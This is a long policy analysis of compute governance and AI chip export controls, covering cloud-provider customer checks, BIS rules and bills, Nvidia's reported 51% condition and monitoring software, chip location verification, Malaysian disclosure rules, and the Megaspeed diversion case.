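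The main weakness of this argument is that a provider can cut off computing time but can't take back what a tenant has already produced with it. A tenant who loses access the day after a training run finishes can still run a copy of the model elsewhere, on far fewer chips. Shutting off access therefore helps only if somebody recognises the problem before the run ends. Heim and Egan were not very worried about this in 2023 because they expected American laboratories to reach each new level of capability first, so the US government would learn of the dangers before Chinese developers got there. Their view depends on that being true for every new generation of models.

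A scheme limited to American providers could also drive customers to foreign ones. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time. Most belonged to US technology companies, and only a minority contained AI chips. Egan and Heim hoped to persuade allies to adopt the same checks, with a threat to withhold chips as a fallback.

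Later proposals are more ambitious. Osborne and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would link KYC to licensing, so that only approved users could get enough computing power to train a frontier model, and inspectors would examine the providers' records. If developers must pass KYC before they can train such a model, a mistaken refusal does them much more harm, and someone has to set the criteria for approval.

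### What providers ask of their tenants

Cloud providers have mostly checked their customers to prevent fraud and ensure payment. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, no law required US providers to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. A small customer could typically open an account with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Providers watched for stolen cards and passwords, and for people who used several accounts to get around the terms of service.

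Providers looked much more closely at large customers. According to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, which might then design a cluster for them. For an order that large, the provider would want evidence of funding, and its engineers would need to know roughly what the cluster was for. A neocloud has even more reason to investigate, because its lenders rely on the customer's contract.

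Heim and Egan argue that compulsory KYC would not simply duplicate the checks providers already run, because companies often do only what the law literally requires and private checks give the government no information. Commercial checks also address a different risk. A provider that has been paid in advance is financially safe even if its customer turns out to be a front company, but a government might care a great deal.

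Customers who rent chips by the hour through a reseller or a marketplace such as Nvidia's probably still face fewer questions. In late 2026, lawyers were still advising data centres to make tenants state a purpose, which suggests that many contracts didn't require one.

The BIS rule of November 2026 will push providers to ask their tenants more questions, because a neocloud that can't tell its chip suppliers who its tenants are risks its next delivery. WilmerHale notes that the rule makes no exception for data centres run by American companies, so Amazon and Microsoft also need to know who their tenants are at foreign sites. But the required questions concern nationality and ownership, and a provider can answer them all without learning which models its tenants are training.

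### The January 2024 rule

The US government has tried to regulate cloud customers directly since 19 January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud providers, mainly because hackers were renting US servers to attack US targets. Biden's order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

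Commerce combined the two in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposed rule published on 29 January 2024. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers and their foreign resellers would each have needed a written customer identification programme, with procedures for collecting, verifying and keeping foreign customers' details. Providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could result in a foreign person training a large model of this kind. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in export law, so a provider couldn't have avoided the duty by not checking how customers used its service.

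A report would have included the customer's name, address, telephone number and IP address, according to FedScoop. Commerce could have blocked a customer or attached conditions to its use of the cloud. Providers would have had to decide which customers might be training such a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. They would have had to judge what a model might be able to do before it existed, largely from the size of the order.

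The proposal covered only foreign customers, so a foreign company could have avoided the cloud provider's checks by renting through an American subsidiary, unless the provider looked into who owned it. Biden's order separately required American developers to report to the government themselves.

The proposal was not binding by itself. According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, it only asked for comments, due by 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the training reports, but the identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule on either the reports or the checks.

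BIS instead used export law. In May 2025 it warned companies that supply chips or services to cloud providers. A provider's plan to use them to train models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A foreign company doing such training could end up on the Entity List if the model might support those uses. This gave providers a reason to ask Chinese tenants about their work, but not a general duty to identify them.

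### Bills on remote access

Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over rented computing. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled technology, as it does for exports, and impose penalties for violations. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored a Senate version, but neither version had become law by mid-November, when BIS issued its own rule.

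The bill still matters because it could settle whether BIS had the authority to issue all parts of that rule. Without the bill, a court could find the existing statute too narrow and strike down some of the controls on data centres.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This could help providers that worry about breaking confidentiality promises, but it would do little about a provider that profits from a suspicious customer, because that provider can choose not to report.

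By 1 December some lawmakers from both parties wanted to go further and add chip controls to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One candidate is a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions of some kind. If the effort fails, sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress in January.

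These bills concern foreign adversaries' access to American chips. None would create the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, since an American laboratory could still rent any number of chips without telling the government.

### Nvidia's reported 51% condition

While Congress debated, Nvidia reportedly told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported this on 3 November 2026, citing five people with knowledge of the matter. The condition reportedly applied worldwide, but only to new contracts, so existing leases could continue.

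Libertad Digital's *Nvidia limita el acceso de China a sus chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's sales and regional teams had passed on the condition orally over the preceding months and that the company put nothing in official documents. Two of the newspaper's sources said that Nvidia introduced the condition in the summer to pre-empt criticism from US lawmakers and others. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

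Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the condition to the news agency AFP. The company said that US policy encourages cloud providers "to win business everywhere they can". That is hard to reconcile with a cap on customers from one country, and may be one reason Nvidia didn't want the cap in writing.

The reports also differ on what the 51% is a share of. Libertad Digital refers to services, and Oh to data-centre leases. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a share of revenue. The difference matters because a provider could pass a revenue test while renting all its AI chips to Chinese companies. If it earned $60 million a year from those rentals and $65 million from ordinary web hosting for local businesses, 52% of its revenue would come from non-Chinese customers.

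Even a limit based on the share of chips rented to Chinese customers would not cap the size of a Chinese tenant's project. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to one Chinese company, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. Yet a provider with 1,000 could not rent 600 to that company, even though they would need almost 14 years for the same run. A provider could also rent more to Chinese customers by finding more customers elsewhere, since each new non-Chinese contract makes room for a Chinese one of nearly the same size.

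A cap of this kind prevents a provider from building a data centre solely for a Chinese company. Such an arrangement gives the tenant many of the benefits of ownership, and a provider with only one customer will find it hard to ask that customer awkward questions. The cap would also have kept a provider's Chinese customers below the 50% threshold at which BIS now considers a Chinese company the "primary" user of a data centre, provided both shares were measured in computing power.

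Tom's Hardware points out that operators also had to start tracking how much of their business was Chinese. This requires them to decide which customers count as Chinese. A spoken instruction leaves it unclear whether to include a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, or a Dutch software company that resells half its capacity in Shanghai. An honest provider that counts both may lose contracts to a competitor that counts neither.

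Nvidia's salespeople have to enforce a condition that could cost them sales. Their main sanction is to withhold the next shipment, which is a serious threat to a provider that is still growing. The condition was also expensive for some providers. One Singapore-based operator told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would hurt its business.

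The 51% condition may already be out of date, given chip sellers' reported warnings in late November against serving any Chinese companies.

### From a number of chips to a training run

The BIS threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is about 758 H100s. At 40% utilization, these perform

758 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes 33 million seconds, or a little over a year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks. An H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format, so a tenant who trains in one could need as little as half the time.

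A much larger run is out of reach. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, a developer needs

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

which takes about 160,000 H100s, more than 200 times the threshold. With 758 it would need over 50 years. If the rule works as written, no Chinese company can carry out such a run in a foreign data centre unless BIS has licensed the supply of the chips.

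The threshold also affects much smaller projects. WilmerHale calls it notably low compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced. That rule would have let each recipient obtain up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). This limit is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

The threshold ignores how long the chips are rented, so it can catch a small job and miss a much larger one. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day performs about 3.4 × 10²³ operations, and its provider's supplier needs a licence. A company that rents 750 for two years performs about 1.9 × 10²⁵, some 55 times as many, and stays below the limit. A threshold in total operations, as Egan and Heim proposed, would treat these two tenants more sensibly. But it would also catch a company that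 served a popular model on 10,000 H100s for a year and never trained anything, because that comes to more than 10²⁶ operations. The provider would then have to distinguish training from serving.

The following table applies the three measures to invented tenants. It treats Nvidia's condition as a share of each provider's chips and uses 10²⁶ as the threshold for total operations.

| Tenant | Total operations | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 49% of the provider's chips? | Above 10²⁶ operations at one provider? |
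|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company with 700 of a provider's 1,000 H100s for two years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese company with 1,000 of 100,000 for a week | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese company with 49,000 of 100,000 for 60 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No | Yes, just |
| Chinese company with 700 of 2,000 at each of 20 unlinked providers for a year | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | No | No | No |
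| American laboratory with 160,000 in Texas for 90 days | 5 × 10²⁶ | Rule doesn't apply | Condition doesn't apply | Yes |

The company with 20 providers stays below all three limits, although it uses 14,000 chips and more total computing than the company with 49,000. It would struggle to use all that computing to train a single model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and ordinary connections between distant sites are slow. If it joined the sites into one pool, they would arguably count as "linked data centers" under the BIS rule, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips. The company would need about 230 providers to complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days this way.

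A company can still use 20 separate clusters to train 20 smaller models, run experiments or serve finished models to its users. Heim and Egan warned that a developer might send such smaller jobs abroad to free its chips at home for a large training run. The foreign providers would then see only routine work, even though they were contributing indirectly to the large run.

Providers would have to compare their customer lists to detect this. Competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another, so Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest. It works only if the customer rents from each provider under the same name, or at least under names with the same identifiable owner. They also suggest that Commerce collect figures from US providers every six months on how much computing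 power customers in each region rent. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals would show up in the totals even if the company behind it had used 20 different names, but the figures would cover only American providers.

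## Checking the chips after delivery

A seller approves a buyer on facts that are true at the time of the sale, and some of those facts will change. Suppose the Singapore company with 512 servers in Johor answers the seller truthfully and passes every check. A year later, it might still sell 100 of the servers to raise cash, a Hong Kong group might buy the company, or a Chinese tenant might replace the current one.

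A dishonest buyer plans from the start to divert the chips. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. He said the shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. More recently, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

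Sellers and governments have several ways to find out whether an approval still holds.

| Method | Who sees the result | What it costs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat visits | The seller, or BIS if it sends its own officials | Staff time and travel for each site | What happens between visits |
| Count by serial number | Whoever does the counting | Hours of work in the hall, and some downtime | Who uses the chips |
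| Contract clauses on resale and audit | The seller, if it uses its rights | Little to write, a lot to enforce in court | Anything, until somebody checks |
| Reports of changed use | The seller or BIS | Paperwork for the buyer | A change that the buyer hides |
| Monitoring software | The operator, and anyone with whom it shares the data | Installation, and some loss of privacy | Chips that don't report, or the identity of the user |
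| Location by signal timing | Whoever runs the reference servers | Reference servers in each region, and a network connection to every chip | The exact building, or the identity of the user |

### Visits, contracts and reports

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites". It did not say how often its staff make these visits or what they have found. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no penalties for customers who do not comply with its new measures.

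If a visit costs $20,000 in staff time and travel, a seller could easily afford several a year for an order of 512 servers. As with vetting, the cost matters more for small orders. Timing also matters, because an operator who expects a visit every March can ship servers out in April and have 11 months before the next one. Unannounced visits at irregular intervals make this harder, but the buyer has to agree to them.

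Inspectors can also be shown the wrong machines. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, though no court has established this, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

The seller gets its right to visit from the sales contract. The contract can require the buyer to ask permission before reselling, give notice of a new owner and admit auditors. These clauses bind only the first buyer, unless the contract requires that buyer to include them in any resale. They also may not bind the landlord of a colocation site, where tenants bring their own machines, so an auditor may need the landlord's permission to enter. The seller's main sanction is withholding the next shipment, which has no effect on a shell company that has already closed.

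Governments can attach more conditions to easier access to chips. Under an earlier US programme for "validated end users", described in Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*, exporters could supply approved data centres without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the host government might have to give security assurances and help arrange on-site compliance reviews.

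Reports of changed use, including the monthly reports and licence applications that the November 2026 rule requires of some companies, depend on the company's honesty. An employee may be a better source. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. For the 512-server order, the largest civil penalty would be about $380 million, so a technician who reported seeing the servers being crated could receive between $38 million and $114 million if BIS collected the full amount. But a shell company may have no money to pay the fine.

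### Counting a sample

An inspector doesn't have to count every chip. Suppose a seller delivered 10,000 chips to a site and 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the seller's delivery records and asks to see those chips. Each has a 95% chance of still being there, so the chance that all 60 are there is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or about 5%.

If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 of them at random (0.6%) will find at least one missing about 95% of the time. The size of the site makes almost no difference, so 60 checks would also be enough for 100,000 chips with 5% missing. The share missing matters much more. If it is 1%, 60 checks find a missing chip only 45% of the time, and the inspector needs about 300 to get back to 95%.

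A missing chip warrants questions but doesn't prove smuggling. If 1% of an honest operator's chips are away for repair, the inspector again has a 45% chance of finding one missing. The operator should then be able to produce the repair records, which the inspector can confirm with the repairer.

The calculation fails if the operator can influence the sample. An inspector who draws the numbers from the operator's inventory instead of the seller's records will never pick a chip that the operator has left off the list. If the inspector sends the 60 numbers a week ahead, the operator has time to bring those chips back or put their labels on other chips. An operator with two sites can move servers from one to the other between visits. An operator can also claim that missing chips are in a room the inspector can't enter because of a tenant's confidentiality agreement.

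Inspectors can spoil the sample themselves by trying to save time. Because the chips come eight to a server, it is easier to open eight servers and check all 64 chips than to look for 60 chips all over the building. But a diverter usually ships whole servers, so the chips in each one are either all present or all missing. The inspector has in effect made only eight checks, and the chance of finding a gap falls to

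1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

A label is also easy to copy. It is much safer to have the chip identify itself electronically, which newer Nvidia chips can do.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software for monitoring large numbers of its chips, which it later named Fleet Intelligence. Customers could choose whether to install it. The operator puts a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, and the operator can view them on a dashboard. The readings include power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory traffic, errors and the state of the links between chips. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

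The version that Nvidia released in May 2026 also checks whether a chip is genuine, a process called attestation. The agent collects measurements of the chip's software and settings, which the chip signs with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it. A replica server would fail because it couldn't produce a valid signature. But attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so operators can use the software to monitor an H100 or H200 but not to prove that the chip is genuine.

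When the software was optional, TechSpot thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia has since made it a condition for some customers. In early November 2026 it reportedly began requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so they have a strong reason to agree. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds based outside the United States. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations.

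Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's July figures imply that the world's deployed AI compute equals about 44 million H100s. Even if each monitored chip were as powerful as five H100s, the software would cover about 1% of the total. The new requirement will raise that share, but it applies to neoclouds, and a shell company can claim to be another kind of business. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted chips had also reached China through purchases for research initiatives.

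The software is free, so the main burdens on the operator are the time it takes to install and the data it has to share. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his company would promise to install it if that helped customers get approved. He complained that the new US rules put honest Malaysian customers who had already passed screening through "an entirely new layer of compliance".

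It is less clear who will see the data. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware, and it describes the software as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. If the operator alone holds the records until an audit, BIS may learn of a missing chip months after the operator does.

### Why monitoring is not a remote shut-off

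The agent can only read data, so Nvidia can't use it to disable a chip. A remote shut-off, or "kill switch", would let the vendor or a government disable a chip that turned up in the wrong country. It would deter smugglers far more than monitoring does, because few buyers would pay $2.8 million for a rack that might stop working the next day.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The objection is serious because anyone who stole the means of sending the shut-off command could disable thousands of lawful data centres at once, and foreign governments would hesitate to depend on hardware that the US government could turn off. It is much weaker against a read-only program whose code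 the customer can inspect.

The drawback of that safety is that whoever holds the chip can remove the program. A smuggler in Shenzhen would not install it, so Nvidia is unlikely to receive a report from a stolen chip in China. It may instead see that a chip in Malaysia has stopped reporting. That chip could be broken, in storage or on its way to China, so somebody has to go and check.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

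Location verification by signal timing is possible because no signal can travel faster than light. In the method Grunewald described to Transformer, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most about 100 kilometres between the server and the chip.

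If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can add delay but can't reduce it below this minimum, so a chip in Shenzhen can't appear to be in Johor unless someone has extracted its secret key and answers from a computer near the landmark. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because the network may be busy or the cable may take a detour. Using several landmarks narrows the area.

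PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia's version of the method can indicate which country a chip is operating in. The method would be less reliable near borders, since a chip in northern Vietnam might respond about as quickly as one just inside China. It also can't detect a sale to a neighboring company. Chips without an internet connection won't respond at all, though a cluster of them can still train a model.

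Transformer reports successful demonstrations of the method with H100s. By December 2025, Nvidia had shown its own version only in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia's technical description of May 2026 explains attestation in detail but mentions no timing check. It refers only to "compute zones", groups of servers that the customer has enrolled at the same location. If BIS audits rely on that enrollment alone, they are relying on the operator's own statement of where the chips are.

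### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

Accounts of the committee's bill differ on its location requirements. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it required neither location tracking nor a remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from the House committee on China, lists location verification among the main requirements. According to ZDNet Korea, vendors would have had to report unauthorized movements of chips and changes of end user, existing security practices could count towards compliance,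 and the Commerce Secretary could waive some rules.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the Act needed to go into the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, and negotiators had not released the final text. According to Eastland, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The choice between the two could matter a lot. Nvidia may have little to change if software that the operator installs counts as inventory monitoring, but vendors may have to redesign their chips if Commerce insists on tracking that an operator can't switch off.

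Huizenga argued that some companies say they know nothing of smuggling while diversion continues. A duty to track and report would make that excuse harder to use. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants every chip that leaves the country to carry a tag showing where it goes. Supporters can also point out that BIS has very limited resources and can't visit every site, so it needs some way to choose among them.

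Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia also said it doesn't install "secret tracking devices" in its products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Bloomberg saw the measures of 30 November as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Nvidia now requires customers to use tracking software, which makes it hard for the company to call tracking infeasible. Tracking can still fairly be called untested, because Nvidia has published no figures on how often its software gets a location wrong or misses a diverted chip.

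### What Malaysia requires

The country where the chips are located has customs officers and can pass laws that bind landlords as well as chip owners. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country, as The Decoder reported in *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The rule lets the government prosecute people who ship chips without a permit, but it doesn't help customs officers find chips in a mislabelled crate.

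On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wanted to know who operates each data centre, which large cloud companies are behind it and where it is. Of 117 approved projects, 55 were running. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the disclosure requirement will cover only chips subject to US export controls, and that the government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

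Power use can reveal an empty data hall but is a poor way to count chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, chips don't always draw their rated power, and the other equipment and cooling vary from site to site. If 26 of the 512 servers in Johor disappeared, the servers' peak demand would fall from about 5.2 megawatts to 5.0, and an ordinary drop in the tenant's workload could easily have the same effect. The utility would probably notice if half the servers disappeared. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for power they reserve but don't use, which would make a sham data centre more expensive to maintain.

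The Malaysian government has very little information to start from. Johari said on 12 November that some companies had rented space in data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Six days later, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, he said he had seen no documents proving this and wanted customs to check shipping manifests. His ministry also had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Jakarta Post that this was understandable, because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements and colocation landlords might not know who was using the computing power.

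On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Company names would give Malaysian officials a starting point, but to count a sample of chips they would also need the serial numbers from the sellers' delivery records. Johari has not said whether data centres will have to disclose serial numbers or admit inspectors.

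## How well the checks have worked

Only the vendors know how many buyers they have approved, and even they don't know how many of those buyers later diverted their chips. The public record consists of cases that investigators, prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. It leaves out the front companies that sellers turned away at the first interview and the diverters nobody has caught, so it could understate or overstate how well screening works.

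### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company formed in Singapore in 2023, had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia by December 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. The company denies this, and nobody has publicly proved the allegation.

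The New York Times reported that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, created the Singapore unit that became Megaspeed, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The Financial Times reported that the executive Alice Huang acquired the unit in 2023 and renamed it, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons*. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

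Nvidia's statement may be true even if both newspapers are right, because the shares could have changed hands. But a seller who checks only the current shareholders will miss a former Chinese parent. The Financial Times reported that server makers buying from Nvidia at scale had to show that their end customers had three years of corporate records and were not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. A seller learns little from either test about a company that has recently changed its owner, name and business, because its older records describe a different enterprise.

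Megaspeed's finances were another warning sign. In 2024 it committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year, according to the New York Times, although it had reported no revenue for 2023. The Associated Press found in Singapore's corporate records that Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, while its revenue reached $294 million. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that only two employees were at its Singapore office when a reporter visited on a weekday in 2025. A cloud company can operate with a small head office, but a seller should have asked who was providing the money.

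Much of Megaspeed's money apparently came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba's subsidiaries lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and that Alibaba was its largest customer. Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Dnews describes in *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. One entry shows a refundable advance of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, under an agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

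A seller who traced that money would have found a Chinese customer, but might have had no reason to refuse the sale, because Chinese companies could still lawfully rent chips abroad at the time. Megaspeed could therefore have told the seller truthfully who would rent the chips and still received them.

Estimates of how much hardware Megaspeed obtained measure different things and overlap, so they can't be added together. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data from 2023 to November 2025, according to Thairath. The Financial Times also reported $4.6 billion, but only for imports by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, from one US-based server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. A Senate letter cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) put purchases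 since June 2024 at more than $4.8 billion. Reuters' figure of $13.3 billion is for contracts, some of which may never have led to a delivery.

Aivres, one of the server makers in this trade, should also have prompted questions. It is a Californian company partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in March 2023. Aivres was not on the list, and Nvidia kept supplying it after deciding it met the compliance rules, according to the Financial Times. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, says Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Nvidia says it has since restricted sales to the company.

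### What Nvidia's visits missed

After delivery, Nvidia spot-checked Megaspeed's sites in Southeast Asia several times in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). In December 2025, Nvidia said its internal review had found no evidence of diversion.

Bloomberg compared Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips with trade records and found a large gap. According to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*, Nvidia had told the US government that the hardware was where it should be, but its count had left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected additional warehouses containing the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it found.

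If Bloomberg's two figures are comparable, the 50,000 missing chips were more than a third of the 136,000 that Megaspeed imported. An inspector with a list of only the other 86,000 could have found all of them in place without accounting for the rest. The missing chips don't prove diversion, since they may have been in the warehouses all along.

Indonesian police raided a local Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of server racks without their processors, according to a Straits Times report cited by NDTV. The report doesn't establish where the processors went. An operator might have moved them lawfully to another site, but it should have records if so.

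Megaspeed also lost data-centre space. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres (BDC), which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders that another customer had taken over all 68.4 megawatts it had earmarked for Megaspeed. A tenant that loses a site of that size has to put its servers elsewhere, so the chip seller has good reason to visit again. Nvidia declined to say whether it had visited Megaspeed's operations at BDC in recent months or knew of the change.

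BIS and the Justice Department said in November 2026 that investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Yet Speedmatrix received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Malaysian trade records show at least 17,544 GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, arriving in November 2025 alone, according to Business Today.

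Nvidia has given two explanations for the shipments. It told the Financial Times that it blocked Megaspeed and a subsidiary in 2025, and that it refuses a server maker's sale if the server maker names either as the recipient. This block has a weakness, because it relies on the server maker to name the recipient. Nvidia has also argued that the Commerce Department permitted the shipments. If so, the government knowingly let them go ahead, perhaps to avoid alerting a company under investigation, though neither side has said so. Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in November 2026, which would have misled anyone who took that label as a sign of approval.

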